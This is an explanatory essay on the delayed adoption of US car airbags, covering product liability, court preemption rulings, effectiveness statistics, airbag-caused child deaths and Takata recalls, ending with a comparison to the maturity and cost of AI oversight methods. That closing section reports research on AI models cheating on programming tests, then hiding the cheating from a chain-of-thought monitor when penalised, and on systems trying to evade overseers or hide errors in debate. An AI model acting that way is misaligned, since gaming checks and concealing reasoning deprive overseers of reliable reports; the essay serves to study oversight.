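In 1977 the Department of Transportation estimated that a person might experience an accidental airbag firing on the road once in 200 lifetimes. It thought even that was probably too high, because General Motors had corrected the early defects. But if a lifetime includes 60 years of riding in cars, that rate means about 8,000 firings a year in a country with 100 million cars. Few would have caused serious injury, but any of them could have led to a lawsuit.

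Liability affected at least two statements that carmakers or their executives made to the government. When Ford signed its agreement with Coleman in January 1977, it insisted on finding product liability insurance comparable to its coverage for the airbag cars it had built in 1972. That April Edward Cole, who had retired from General Motors, told Adams that he favored passive restraints but that the industry needed six years to solve problems with mass production and product liability. Cole had first tried to avoid testifying, telling Joan Claybrook that "the boys were really pressuring me", so he may not have been speaking entirely for himself.

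Allstate tried to remove liability as an objection by offering to insure General Motors against liability for airbag cars at the same rate as for other cars. Adams cited the offer when he issued his rule. Allstate was campaigning for the rule, so it had a reason to sound confident, but it was also offering to bear the losses if it was wrong.

Albaum suggests that General Motors' real reasons for turning against airbags in the late 1970s may have been product liability and the effect of their cost on sales. The evidence for cost is stronger. In September 1979 the company dropped airbags from its 1980 models after tests showed a danger to out-of-position children, and those results would have been damaging evidence in court. But by November it said it had the problem under control. When it cancelled its remaining plans in June 1980, it said it wanted to save about $20 million in a year of poor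 sales.

When Mercedes-Benz announced in January 1983 that it would sell airbags in the United States, it called them a "supplemental restraint system", to be used with a seat belt. Other carmakers copied the name, which drivers still see on their steering wheels. Albaum thinks the name may have been a defense against lawsuits, but it also reflected the engineers' belief that the belt was the main protection.

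### Suits over missing airbags

In 1981 Patricia Wood was riding without a seat belt in a 1976 Chevrolet Blazer when it left the road and hit a tree. The crash left her quadriplegic. She sued General Motors in Massachusetts, claiming that the Blazer was defective because it had no passive restraint such as an airbag.

Others brought similar suits. Ford settled one of the best known, *Burgess v. Ford*. A settlement creates no precedent and is weak evidence about the merits of the claim, since a company may pay to avoid the cost and publicity of a trial. The federal government knew of no suit over a missing airbag that had reached a judgment when it advised the Supreme Court on Wood's case in the 1989 term.

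The main obstacle for these plaintiffs was preemption, the rule that federal law can block lawsuits or state laws that conflict with it. One clause of the 1966 Act barred states from setting a safety standard that differed from a federal standard on the same aspect of a car's performance. But another clause provided that meeting a federal standard did not exempt anyone from liability under common law, the law that judges develop through cases.

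Standard 208 had let General Motors build the Blazer with ordinary belts. The company argued that a jury award for the missing airbag would amount to a state rule requiring one. The trial judge let the case proceed, but in 1988 the First Circuit, a federal appeals court, ruled for the company. The majority reasoned that suits over defective design were only beginning to appear in 1966, so Congress could not have foreseen them when it preserved common-law liability. It also said that damages would push manufacturers to install airbags much as a regulation would, upsetting the national uniformity that Congress wanted. Judge Bruce Selya called the question close but dissented, arguing that a carmaker remained free to redesign its cars or pay the awards. Over the next two years, other federal appeals courts also blocked such claims.

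The Department of Justice's *Brief for the United States as Amicus Curiae*, which the Supreme Court requested in Wood's case, rejected the First Circuit's reasoning but still sided with the carmakers on cars built under the 1984 rule. The department thought Congress had deliberately accepted some tension between uniform standards and compensation for victims, so a plaintiff could normally win even if the car met every federal standard. The exception was a suit that would defeat a specific federal safety policy. The brief gave the example of a headrest, which must be large enough to protect the driver but small enough not to block the view. If the regulator set its size to balance the two, a jury could not find it defective for being too small.

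The department then applied the exception to airbags. In 1984 Dole had rejected an airbag-only rule and encouraged a mixture of devices, partly to win public acceptance and partly to collect better data. The department argued that large awards would push mass producers to put airbags in every car, ending the mixture. But it also told the Court that there was no need to hear the case, because the appeals courts agreed on the outcome. The justices declined the case in 1990, so the First Circuit's ruling stood.

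### *Geier* and *Williamson*

During the 1990s several state supreme courts allowed suits over missing airbags, creating a disagreement among courts that had not existed in 1990. The U.S. Supreme Court settled it in *Geier v. American Honda Motor Co.* (2000). Alexis Geier had driven her 1987 Honda Accord into a tree in Washington, D.C., in 1992 and was seriously hurt despite wearing her lap and shoulder belts. The car had no airbag, and Standard 208 required passive restraints in only 10% of each company's cars for that model year.

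The Court ruled for Honda by 5 votes to 4. Justice Stephen Breyer's opinion had three steps:

1. The clause that barred different state standards did not cover Geier's suit, because the clause on common-law liability showed that Congress meant some suits to survive.
2. That second clause did not protect a suit that actually conflicted with a federal regulation.
3. Geier's suit did conflict, because the 1984 rule deliberately sought a variety of devices and a gradual phase-in, and a legal duty to install airbags would have required all similar cars to have them at once.

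Breyer gave some weight to the government's view of the rule, which it had held consistently since its brief in Wood's case. Justice John Paul Stevens, writing for the four dissenters, replied that the percentages in the 1984 rule were minimums, and that lawsuits that made companies move faster would have served the rule's only stated goal, reducing deaths and injuries. He also objected that the majority had found the conflict mostly in the rule's history and the department's commentary, when the text of the standard did not forbid such suits.

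Both opinions describe part of what Dole did. Her fears about cost and a public backlash support Breyer. But she also gave extra credit for airbags and let any company comply by putting them in every car, so it is harder to see how a few more airbags would have harmed her policy.

The Court limited *Geier* in *Williamson v. Mazda Motor of America* (2011). Thanh Williamson died in a 2002 head-on collision while riding in a 1993 Mazda minivan. Her inner rear seat had only a lap belt, and relatives wearing lap and shoulder belts survived. The version of Standard 208 that applied to the van let Mazda choose either type of belt for that seat, and the California courts dismissed the family's suit because they thought *Geier* protected the choice.

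The Supreme Court reversed them without dissent. Breyer, who again wrote the opinion, explained that federal standards often give manufacturers options. A suit over one of those options conflicts with the standard only if keeping them open was a significant objective of the regulator. That was true of the 1984 standard, but the department had allowed lap belts in the inner rear seats mainly because it doubted that shoulder belts there were worth the cost, and it had no policy of encouraging a mixture. *Geier* still blocks suits like Alexis Geier's, but a carmaker can no longer defeat a claim simply by showing that a federal rule allowed its design.

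### Did the threat of suits put airbags into cars?

Without preemption, the threat from lawsuits could have been large. If a company had to pay $2 million for each case it lost over a missing airbag, 160 losses would cost it $320 million, as much as fitting a million cars with airbags at NHTSA's 1984 price of $320 each. NHTSA also estimated that airbags in every car would prevent about 6,830 deaths and 120,000 moderate to critical injuries a year. Americans were buying about 10 million new cars a year, including imports, so airbags would prevent roughly 680 deaths and 12,000 such injuries over the life of each million cars.

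Installing airbags would therefore have saved a company money if it expected to pay $2 million for about one in four of those deaths, or for one in eighty of the deaths and injuries together. Most of the injuries would have brought much smaller awards, the payments would have come years after the sale, and some juries would have reduced the damages because the victim was not wearing a belt. But the cost would have mattered even if plaintiffs seldom won.

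Schaffer made a similar prediction in 1983, telling Dole's department that product liability alone might force carmakers to use airbags. The timing only partly fits. The law was still unsettled when Ford planned its driver airbags and when Chrysler made them standard equipment in May 1988, since the First Circuit did not rule against Wood until that December. Executives may well have thought about future juries, but the reasons Ford gave the government in 1986 were a shortage of engineers and problems with the passenger bag.

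Fear of lawsuits over missing airbags doesn't easily explain why airbags spread in the early 1990s. Federal appeals courts largely removed that threat between 1988 and 1990, yet carmakers put driver airbags in 27% of 1990 cars and almost all 1995 cars. Liability may have added to the pressure in the mid-1980s, but the passive restraint deadline and buyers' dislike of automatic belts were enough to explain the change.

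## How well did airbags work, and what did the delay cost?

By the mid-1990s, enough cars had airbags for NHTSA to check its forecasts against real crashes. Airbags alone prevented far fewer deaths than the agency had predicted in 1984. Seat belts worked about as well as predicted, and by then about two-thirds of drivers wore them. By NHTSA's latest count, frontal airbags saved about 70,000 lives in the United States through 2019. They also killed nearly 300 people, mostly children, in minor and moderate crashes.

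### Forecasts and results

Kahane (2015), in *Lives Saved by Vehicle Safety Technologies*, reviewed NHTSA's evidence on belts and other equipment. The table compares his figure for belts, and the airbag figures NHTSA gave Congress in 2001, with the earlier forecasts. The percentages are reductions in the risk of death compared with a front-seat occupant with neither a belt nor an airbag.

| | Forecast | Result |
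|---|---|---|
| Airbag without a belt | 18% (General Motors, 1973); 20–40% (NHTSA, 1984) | 14% for drivers |
| Lap and shoulder belt without an airbag | 31% (General Motors, 1973); 40–50% (NHTSA, 1984) | 45% |
| Airbag with a lap and shoulder belt | 45–55% (NHTSA, 1984) | 51% |
| Lives that airbags save in a year | 6,830 with airbags in every car (NHTSA, 1984) | 4,330 in 2019, in cars and light trucks |
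| Belt use | 40–70% with a law in every state (NHTSA, 1984) | 14% in 1983, 68% in 1995, 84% in 2009 |

General Motors' engineers came closest on the airbag but badly underestimated belts. NHTSA was right about belts and about the combination.

Airbags did less than NHTSA hoped, mainly because a frontal airbag helps little in side impacts and rollovers. In 1999 the U.S. Department of Transportation reported that airbags cut drivers' risk of death by 31% when the impact came from straight ahead, 19% in all frontal crashes and 11% in all crashes. Frontal crashes caused about 64% of front-seat deaths at the time, so a 19% reduction in those would cut total deaths by about 12%, close to the measured 11%.

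In the 1970s, both sides thought that about 65 to 72% of people would have to wear belts to match airbags in every car. These results suggest a lower figure. At the 12.5% belt use of 1984, airbags in every car would have cut front-seat deaths by about 19%, assuming a 14% reduction for people without belts and 51% for people wearing them. Belts alone would achieve the same reduction if about 41% of people wore them, and drivers in NHTSA's 19-city survey reached 42% in 1987. The true break-even point is probably somewhat higher, because careful people buckle up first. Still, the carmakers' case for belt laws was stronger than anyone could prove at the time.

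Kahane's review also helps settle whether people would leave detachable automatic belts connected, the question on which the Supreme Court split 5 to 4. Carmakers sold 31 million cars with automatic belts. One of the two main types was a complete lap and shoulder belt attached to the door, with a buckle. In 1987 the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety checked 253 parked cars with this type and found that owners had unbuckled more than 99% of the belts, which then worked like ordinary belts. By 1994 people used them 69% of the time, the same rate as for ordinary belts in cars of the same age.

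The other type was a shoulder belt alone, sometimes moved by a motor. More than 95% of these belts were still connected in 1987, and use in 1994 was 75 to 78%. Many of these cars had a separate lap belt that people had to fasten themselves, and only 29% did in a North Carolina survey. Raymond Peck's forecast was therefore about right for the complete belts, and Justice White's point about inertia was right for the shoulder belts.

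### How NHTSA measures a device's effect

Comparing the death rates of people with and without belts would give the wrong answer, because careful drivers buckle up more and crash less. NHTSA got around this by using the other person in the same car for comparison, since both had been through the same crash. Kahane describes a study of crashes between 1977 and 1985 that killed the driver, the front passenger or both:

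| Who wore a lap and shoulder belt | Drivers killed | Passengers killed | Drivers killed per passenger killed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 16,503 | 16,786 | 0.98 |
| Driver only | 288 | 589 | 0.49 |
| Passenger only | 374 | 226 | 1.65 |
| Both | 739 | 895 | 0.83 |

When neither the driver nor the front passenger wore a belt, there were 0.98 driver deaths for each passenger death. When only the driver wore one, the ratio was 0.49, so the belt halved the driver's risk. Belts also halved drivers' risk when the passenger was belted, lowering the ratio from 1.65 to 0.83. Belts cut passengers' risk by about 41%, and Kahane's combined estimate for both seats was 47.8%.

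The method stopped working after 1985 because states had begun to fine people for not wearing belts, which gave survivors a reason to claim they had worn one. Estimated belt effectiveness jumped above 60% in 1986 and stayed there, so NHTSA had to work out a correction factor before it could use the later data.

Airbags avoid that problem, because investigators can see whether a car has one. Kahane explains in a conference paper that NHTSA compares cars of the same model built just before and just after the model got airbags. The two versions are likely to have similar buyers, so the comparison depends less on who chooses safer cars. Using fatal crashes from 1986 to early 1996, NHTSA found that driver airbags reduced deaths by 11% among all drivers, belted or not.

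We can estimate how many lives airbags saved from their effectiveness and the number of deaths in cars that had them. If airbags prevent 11% of deaths, then 89 deaths in those cars imply that 100 people would have died without airbags, so airbags saved 11. The yearly total depends on how many vehicles have airbags, how far people drive them and how many people die in them anyway.

### Lives saved and their price

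Frontal airbags saved an estimated 4,330 lives in 2019 and 70,059 in all through that year, according to the newest NHTSA figures in Mueller's *Airbags*, an overview for the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety. NHTSA's *50 Years of Vehicle Safety Standards Saved Hundreds of Thousands of Lives* reports that federal vehicle standards as a whole prevented 860,000 deaths between 1968 and 2019, so the airbag total is about 8% of the deaths prevented.

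Mueller reports that in frontal crashes a belt cuts the risk of death by 50%, an airbag by 34%, and the two together by 61%. An airbag therefore removes about a fifth of the risk that remains for someone wearing a belt.

The newest estimates of lives saved are not comparable with older ones. NHTSA's earlier running total rose from 27,022 in July 2008 to 28,244 in January 2009, or about 2,400 a year. About four-fifths of vehicles then had driver airbags, and NHTSA expected about nine-tenths to have them by 2020. That increase explains only a small part of the rise from about 2,400 to 4,330 lives a year, so most of the rise probably comes from a different way of counting.

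In 1997 John Graham and colleagues at Harvard published a cost-effectiveness study of airbags in the *Journal of the American Medical Association*. They measured the benefit in quality-adjusted life years, which count a year in poor health as less than a full year. Assuming that half of all people wore belts, they estimated that driver airbags cost about $24,000 for each such year saved, and that adding passenger airbags cost about $61,000. The passenger figure was higher because the seat is often empty and because the airbag was killing children. Both figures were within the range of what Americans routinely paid for medical care.

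By a rougher calculation, the disappointing results about double the cost of each life saved. Fitting airbags to 10 million new cars a year at NHTSA's 1984 price of $320 would cost $3.2 billion. That is about $470,000 a life if airbags save the 6,830 people NHTSA forecast, and about $940,000 if they save about half as many, as their measured effectiveness implies.

### Deaths caused by airbags

According to NHTSA's *Counts of Frontal Air Bag Related Fatalities and Seriously Injured Persons* (2009), frontal airbags killed 296 people in minor or moderate crashes from 1990 through 2008. Yearly deaths rose from 1 in 1990 to 14 in 1995 and 34 in 1996, peaked at 52 in 1997, and fell to 14 in 2002 and 1 in 2008.

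Children accounted for 191 of the deaths. Passenger airbags killed 183 of them, and 138 of those children were unrestrained or wore their belts wrongly. In 115 of those 138 cases, the driver had braked before the crash. Braking moves an unrestrained child toward the dashboard just before the bag inflates.

Another 29 were infants in rear-facing seats, which put a baby's head right next to the airbag. In September 1995 a five-month-old girl in California died in such a seat, although her parents had secured it properly and the crash changed the car's speed by less than 10 mph.

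Airbags also killed 92 adult drivers, 58 of whom wore no seat belt. Thirty-three of the drivers were women 5 feet 2 inches or shorter, who tend to sit close to the steering wheel.

NHTSA's count of lives saved by airbags at the time was about 95 times the number of deaths they caused, but the people saved and the people killed were different groups. Its estimate of the benefit to front passengers covers only people aged 13 and over, so younger children faced a new danger without a measured benefit.

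### Why the bags were so forceful

Much of the danger came from the crash test. Standard 208 still included a 30 mph barrier crash with unbelted dummies the size of an average man. To pass, a bag had to stop the dummy without help from a belt, which took a large bag and a powerful inflator. A gentler bag designed for people who wore belts would probably have failed.

The test dated from a time when few people wore seat belts. By 1995 most people did, but the test still required bags strong enough for an unbelted man. NHTSA did not test with dummies of children or small women, although General Motors and Ford had described the danger to children in 1969 and 1970.

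NHTSA had some early warning of its own. According to *Special Crash Investigations*, its 2010 review, the agency's investigators confirmed the first death from an airbag in 1991 and the first child death in 1993. The agency also warned parents in 1991 about child seats in cars with airbags. But in 1996, 78% of parents still thought a child of eight or under could safely ride in front of a passenger airbag.

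The agency then took several steps:

- **1995:** It extended a policy that let carmakers fit a switch to turn off the passenger airbag in vehicles with no rear seat or a very small one.
- **1996:** It brought carmakers, suppliers, insurers and safety groups into a campaign for belts and child seats, to which they pledged almost $10 million. It also required clearer warning labels.
- **March 1997:** It let carmakers certify their cars with a sled test in place of the barrier crash, so that they could weaken the bags.
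- **November 1997:** It let dealers install switches for owners who applied with a good reason.
- **2000:** It issued a rule for advanced airbags, which carmakers phased in from the 2003 model year and had to fit in all light vehicles from September 2007. The rule added tests with dummies of different sizes. Most companies complied by using sensors that turn off the passenger airbag when a child is in the seat.

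The sled decelerated more gently than a car hitting a wall, so a less powerful bag could pass. NHTSA expected carmakers to cut the power by 20 to 35%. In practice, the peak pressure fell by 13 to 16%, and the pressure rose 24 to 30% more slowly.

Parents' behavior and the weaker bags both contributed to the fall in deaths. NHTSA looked at where 363,579 children had been sitting in crashes in Florida, Maryland and Utah:

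| Age | In the front seat, 1995 | In the front seat, 2001 | Change in airbag deaths |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0–3 | 26% | 8% | Down by about two-thirds |
| 4–7 | 33% | 19% | Down by half |
| 8–12 | 39% | 35% | Down only a little |

Deaths fell most in the age group that moved to the back seat most, which is good evidence that the campaign worked. Death rates by model year are evidence that the redesign also worked. Passenger airbags killed 0.234 children per million vehicle-years in 1997 models and 0.065 in 1998 models, the first with weaker bags. Families drove both during nearly the same years, so the campaign cannot explain most of the difference.

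NHTSA compared the early airbags with the weaker ones that replaced them and found that, in frontal crashes, children's risk of death was 45% lower with the weaker bags. Protection for drivers and for passengers aged 13 and over did not change significantly. The extra force of the early bags had therefore endangered children without measurably helping adults, and the agency could have changed its test years earlier with little loss of protection for adults. The advanced airbags did not protect adults measurably better or worse than the weakened ones. NHTSA found 4% fewer deaths among drivers and 2% more among passengers, but neither difference was statistically significant. By the end of 2008, its investigators had confirmed no child deaths from airbags in vehicles of the 2004 model year or later.

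### Takata's inflators

The largest airbag recall concerns a manufacturing problem with inflators from the Japanese supplier Takata. Their propellant, ammonium nitrate, can break down after years of heat and humidity. The inflator may then burst and throw metal fragments at the car's occupants.

About 67 million Takata airbags are under recall in the United States, according to EconoTimes' *Takata Fund Trustee Urges States To Require Recall Completion* (2026). Exploding inflators have killed 28 people in the country and injured at least 400, according to NHTSA figures in Inquisitr's *Honda and Toyota recall more than 1.1 million U.S. vehicles* (2026).

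The Takata recall is still growing. In November 2026 Honda and Toyota announced a recall of about 1.6 million more vehicles, about 1.1 million of them in the United States, according to Claims Journal's *Honda, Toyota Recalling 1.6 Million Vehicles Over Takata Airbag Rupture Risk* (2026). Their inflators contain a drying agent that Takata added to prevent ruptures, but Honda found through monitoring that the propellant in some of them was breaking down anyway. Neither company knew of a rupture in the vehicles it was recalling. On 1 December the trustee of the fund that compensates Takata's victims asked officials in 56 states and territories to require owners to complete recall repairs when they renew a registration, have a car inspected or sell it.

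Takata's defect has killed about a tenth as many Americans as the force of properly working airbags did. The defect took years to appear, so no crash test of a new car could have revealed it.

### How long was the delay?

The answer depends on the starting point:

| From | To | Time |
|---|---|---|
| Hetrick's patent, August 1953 | Airbags required in every new car, September 1997 | 44 years |
| Eaton and Ford's published tests, January 1968 | Airbags required in every new car, September 1997 | Almost 30 years |
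| A workable airbag for adults in large cars, 1972–74 | Driver airbags in half of new cars, 1992 model year | About 18 to 20 years |
| Airbags required in every new car, September 1997 | Driver airbags in about 92% of vehicles on the road, 2020 (NHTSA's forecast) | 23 years |

Counting from the 1953 patent gives the most striking delay but the least useful one, because for the first 20 years nobody could build an airbag that was fast enough. Counting from 1968 still includes several years of necessary engineering. The period from the early 1970s to the early 1990s is the best measure of the delay that carmakers, regulators and politicians could have shortened. The last row shows that a requirement for new cars takes decades to reach everyone, so people keep dying because of a delay long after it ends.

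### What the delay cost

Suppose airbags in every car on the road would save *L* lives a year. If cars last 15 years, each model year makes up about a fifteenth of the cars on the road, so putting airbags in it saves about *L*/15 lives a year for 15 years, or *L* in total. Every model year sold without airbags therefore leads to about *L* more deaths over the life of those cars.

NHTSA's 1984 estimates are a starting point for *L*. The agency expected 6,720 fewer deaths a year if belt use rose from 12.5% to 70%. It assumed that belts prevent about 45% of deaths, which implies that about 26,000 people a year would have died in the front seats of cars if nobody had worn a belt. Airbags prevent 14 percentage points of those deaths among people without belts and 6 points among people with them (51% minus 45%). At 12.5% belt use, that gives an *L* of about 3,400, half of NHTSA's forecast.

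The number of model years lost also requires an assumption. NHTSA's 1974 proposal would have taken effect with the 1977 models. Driver airbags actually spread from about 5% of new cars in the 1989 model year to almost all in 1995. If they had followed the same course from 1977, the whole process would have happened 12 years earlier, and the cost of the delay is 12 times *L*:

| Assumptions | *L* | Lives lost over 12 model years |
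|---|---|---|
| NHTSA's 1984 forecast | 6,830 | 82,000 |
| Measured effectiveness, 12.5% belt use | 3,400 | 41,000 |
| Measured effectiveness, 40% belt use | 2,800 | 34,000 |
| Measured effectiveness, 70% belt use | 2,200 | 26,000 |
| 40% belt use, airbags two-thirds as effective | 1,900 | 22,000 |

The 40% row is the best single guess for airbags as good as those of the 1990s, because cars from the 1977 to 1988 model years were on the road while belt use rose from under 15% to more than 60%. Higher belt use reduces the loss, but by less than NHTSA's forecasts implied, because airbags still help people wearing belts.

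The last row allows for the cruder airbags of the 1970s, though its two-thirds figure is only an assumption. General Motors sold too few cars with airbags to determine the real figure. However, its engineers had already worked on gentler inflation in milder crashes, a feature other companies did not adopt widely until decades later.

Early airbags would also have killed more children. In 1996–97 passenger airbags killed about 80 children a year for every 100 million vehicles that had them. In the 1970s, when few families used child seats, the rate could easily have been two or three times as high. At these rates, a fleet of 100 million cars would have had between 1,000 and 3,000 such deaths over 12 model years. That is a small fraction of the lives saved, but perhaps enough to end the program.

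In the 1990s, 52 deaths from airbags in a year caused a national outcry. The National Academies' *Expanding Airbags amid Public Outcry* (2026), a case study for decision-makers, classifies the choice facing Ricardo Martinez, then head of NHTSA, as a crisis. Martinez kept the airbag requirement. He had the support of the 1991 law, and most adults already wore seat belts. A regulator in 1978 would have had neither advantage, and Congress had banned the seat-belt interlock four years earlier over much less.

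The estimate depends most on what would have happened to belt laws. Carmakers campaigned for those laws to escape Elizabeth Dole's 1984 rule, a reason they would not have had if every car had already had airbags. Even with airbags in every car, each percentage point of belt use would have saved about 100 lives a year, so belt use about 29 points lower would have cancelled the whole benefit of early airbags. Belt use rose by almost exactly that much between 1984 and 1987.

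A permanent loss on that scale is unlikely, since most states had already accepted child-seat laws and other countries were adopting belt laws without any dispute over airbags. A delay of a few years in belt laws is plausible, and would have led to several thousand deaths. Allowing for that and for the children, the delay in airbags probably led to between 15,000 and 35,000 deaths.

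## Are costly AI oversight methods where airbags once were?

The airbag delay led to avoidable deaths only after carmakers had an airbag that worked, sometime between 1972 and 1974. Before that, Hetrick had patented the idea and Eaton had demonstrated it in laboratory sled tests. Most scalable oversight methods are still at about the sled-test stage. The main exception is monitoring, in which software reads what a model writes while it reasons. Monitoring is a working product, and at least one large developer spends heavily on it.

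Dario Amodei and colleagues used the term "scalable oversight" in 2016 for the problem of training AI systems with limited human attention. In 2022, Samuel Bowman and colleagues used it for the harder problem of supervising systems that may outperform people at most of the skills a task needs. Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield (2026), in *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research*, argue that the volume of AI output overwhelms reviewers before its difficulty does. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google report that AI writes at least 75% of their new code. Daniel Selsam, an OpenAI researcher, wrote in 2026 that he barely looks at raw code any more.

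### Debate between models

Geoffrey Irving and colleagues proposed debate in 2018. Two models argue for opposing answers, and a weaker judge, either a person or another model, picks the winner. Developers would reward the winner during training, hoping that a true answer is easier to defend than a false one.

Suppose a model claims that 1,024 numbers add up to a certain total, and the judge has time to look up only one of them. The model must state a subtotal for each half of the list. If the total is wrong, either the subtotals do not add up to it, which the judge can see, or one of them is wrong, and the opponent points to that half. The model then splits that half in the same way. After ten rounds, the judge has done ten additions instead of 1,023 and looks up the one number that remains.

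Irving and colleagues proved that, with perfect debaters, a judge who can make only quick checks could settle any problem in PSPACE, the very large class of problems that a computer can solve with a reasonable amount of memory, however long it takes. But developers have to train their debaters, and training may not produce perfect play, so *Towards a Theory of Learnability via Debate* (2026) argues that research on scalable oversight should concentrate on what models can learn.

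The opponent must also be able to find the error. In a long argument, a dishonest model may hide a mistake that neither side can locate. According to *When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate* (2026), a 2025 version of debate deals with this problem, but only under certain assumptions about how stable the argument is. The paper also raises the concern that honest debaters who obey the rules can still reveal information in the transcript that they should not disclose.

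The early experiments were encouraging. Julian Michael and colleagues (2023) had people judge answers to questions about stories that only the debaters could read. The judges were right 84% of the time after a debate and 74% after a "consultancy", in which a single model argued for an answer that was wrong half the time. Many of the consultancy errors arose because the consultant obscured the relevant evidence, according to *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026). In a similar test by Akbir Khan and colleagues (2024), debate raised the accuracy of human judges from 60% to 88% and that of AI judges from 48% to 76%.

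Joshua Engels and colleagues tested how oversight holds up as the gap in ability grows, in *Scaling Laws for Scalable Oversight* (2025). They had models of different strengths play four games between an overseer and a system that tries to get past it, and rated both sides on the Elo scale used in chess. They then calculated how often oversight would succeed if a trusted model supervised a slightly stronger one, which supervised a stronger one still. At a total gap of 400 points, at which the stronger player would normally win about ten games for each one it lost, the rates were:

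| Game | Oversight succeeds |
|---|---|
| Debate | 51.7% |
| Mafia, a game of hidden roles | 13.5% |
| Finding a backdoor planted in code | 10.0% |
| Wargames | 9.4% |

Debate did best, but it failed almost half the time, and all four success rates fell as the supervised system grew stronger. These were small games, so the percentages are a poor guide to how a real developer would fare, though the downward trend is more informative.

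Two experiments from 2026 reached different results on whether debate helps weaker AI judges. In *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026), a weaker model scored a stronger model's answers. Its scores were more useful as a training signal when it saw a critic's argument as well as the problem and the proposed answer. In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (2026), researchers recorded what each judge believed before the debate, so that they would not credit debate with what the judge already knew. People corrected their mistakes through debate, but weaker AI judges did not.

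The tasks were different, so both results may be right. But if the second result holds generally, debate needs human judges, and developers cannot afford them for millions of training examples.

Debate is at the stage of a laboratory demonstration. The researchers knew the right answers in advance and often told each debater which side to take, much as Eaton's engineers filled the bag before the sled stopped. The experiments are good evidence that hearing both sides helps a judge, but weak evidence that a model trained this way would be honest about questions nobody can check.

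### Critique and smaller steps

AI-assisted critique is simpler. One model looks for faults in another's work, and a person uses its findings to decide whether to accept the work. In 2022 William Saunders and colleagues at OpenAI found that critiques written by a model helped people find about 50% more flaws in summaries. In 2024 another OpenAI team trained a model called CriticGPT to review code. On code with naturally occurring errors, evaluators preferred its critiques to those of human reviewers 63% of the time, although CriticGPT also reported some bugs that did not exist.

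Developers now use this method in ordinary work. Boris Cherny, who created Anthropic's coding tool Claude Code, listed automatic reviews among the safeguards at the company's current stage of AI adoption, in which people step in only for exceptions. But Bodkin and colleagues know of no documented case of a leading developer using a scalable oversight protocol in production. Both can be true if a protocol means a procedure designed to work even when people can't judge the output themselves. Automatic reviewers already catch ordinary mistakes, but there is much less evidence that they would catch a mistake that a capable model was hiding.

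Another approach is to break a task into parts that a person can check. In iterated amplification, which Paul Christiano and colleagues proposed in 2018, a person answers a hard question by giving easier subquestions to copies of a model and combining the answers. The developer trains the model on the combined answers and repeats the process with harder questions. OpenAI tried a version of this in 2021 by having a model summarise sections of a book and then summarise the summaries. About 5% of the final summaries scored as well as the average one written by a person.

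Step-by-step supervision has worked better. Hunter Lightman and colleagues, in *Let's Verify Step by Step* (2023), paid people to mark each line of a model's solutions to math problems as right or wrong. They trained a second model on those marks and used it to choose the best of many solutions to each problem. It chose a correct solution for 78% of the test problems, compared with 72% for a model trained only on whether final answers were right.

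*Trustworthy Agentic AI*, a 2026 review, notes that the evidence for breaking tasks into parts comes mainly from mathematics and code, where someone can verify the answer to each step. Open-ended work often has no such steps. The method is therefore close to a product in a few fields but little more than an idea in most others. The review considers it too early to rank oversight methods for AI systems that act on their own.

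### Training on a weaker model's labels

Weak-to-strong training is an attempt to study in advance what happens when people supervise systems more capable than themselves. A small model stands in for the people. Researchers train it on correct answers, have it label new examples, and train a larger model on those imperfect labels. They also train a copy of the larger model on correct answers to see how well the larger model could have done.

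If the small model scores 60%, the fully trained large model 90%, and the large model trained on the small model's labels 80%, the method has recovered two-thirds of the gap between the first two. Collin Burns and colleagues at OpenAI reported the first large tests in 2023. They trained GPT-4 on labels from a model about as capable as GPT-2, which was four years older. GPT-4 performed close to the level of GPT-3.5 on language tasks when the training also reinforced its own confident answers.

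The method did much worse at predicting which of two chatbot replies people would prefer, which matters because developers use such predictions to train their products. *When In-Distribution Gains Fail* (2026) finds, on the same problem, that improvements on familiar data can disappear when the preferences change. Those unfamiliar cases are exactly where a developer would want to use the method or a regulator would want to require it. Weak-to-strong training is also a laboratory demonstration, and it is less direct than debate because a small model may not make the same mistakes as a person.

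### Reading a model's reasoning

Many current models write out their reasoning step by step before they answer. *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (2026), a brief from the industry body Frontier Model Forum, presents this "chain of thought" as a partial way around the problem that nobody can see how a model reaches its output. A monitor, usually another model, reads the text and flags signs of deception or cheating.

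Bowen Baker and colleagues at OpenAI published the best-known test in March 2025. They studied a model that was learning to solve programming tasks and had begun to cheat, for example by making the tests pass without doing the work. The monitor was GPT-4o, an older and weaker model. It caught 95% of the cheating when it could read the other model's reasoning and 60% when it could see only its actions.

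The researchers then penalised the model for reasoning that the monitor flagged. The model kept cheating but stopped writing about it, so the monitor could no longer detect the cheating. A developer therefore has to leave the reasoning alone in training if it wants the monitor to keep working.

*Chain of Thought Monitorability* (Korbak, Balesni and colleagues, 2025), whose many co-authors include researchers from competing developers, calls this kind of oversight a new and fragile opportunity. *Reward Misspecification Degrades Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (2026) lists several ways to lose it. A developer may accidentally let the system that grades answers see the reasoning too, or may adopt models that reason in internal numbers instead of words. The paper adds that badly chosen rewards can also make the reasoning less useful to a monitor.

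Even so, monitoring is in daily use. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (August 2026) describes a multi-stage system. Small detectors check the model's internal activity at every token, a unit of text about the length of a short word. They pass suspicious cases to more powerful automated investigators, which examine the model's reasoning and actions together. If staff cannot establish within 30 minutes that a top-priority alert is false, they are expected to pause the activity.

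OpenAI requires this for all reinforcement learning (training by reward) and all evaluations that use tools, for models at least as capable as its Sol line. In August it extended the requirement to every use of its Astra model with tools, because Astra might have critical hacking abilities. The method is well past the sled-test stage. Like the airbags General Motors sold in 1974, it is in real use but has a short record and known ways to fail.

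### What oversight costs

Oversight cost is what a developer gives up to use an oversight method. It can take the form of computing, expert labour, delay or lost performance. Published figures are scarce:

| Cost | Example |
|---|---|
| Computing | Monitoring adds about 20% to the computing used to run the monitored models (OpenAI, August 2026) |
| Expert labour | 800,000 marks on single steps of mathematics solutions (Lightman and colleagues, 2023) |
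| Delay | A two-week pause in some reinforcement learning, announced in August 2026, and a pause in training and evaluating the most capable models from 20 September to 1 October (OpenAI) |
| Lost performance | No general figure |

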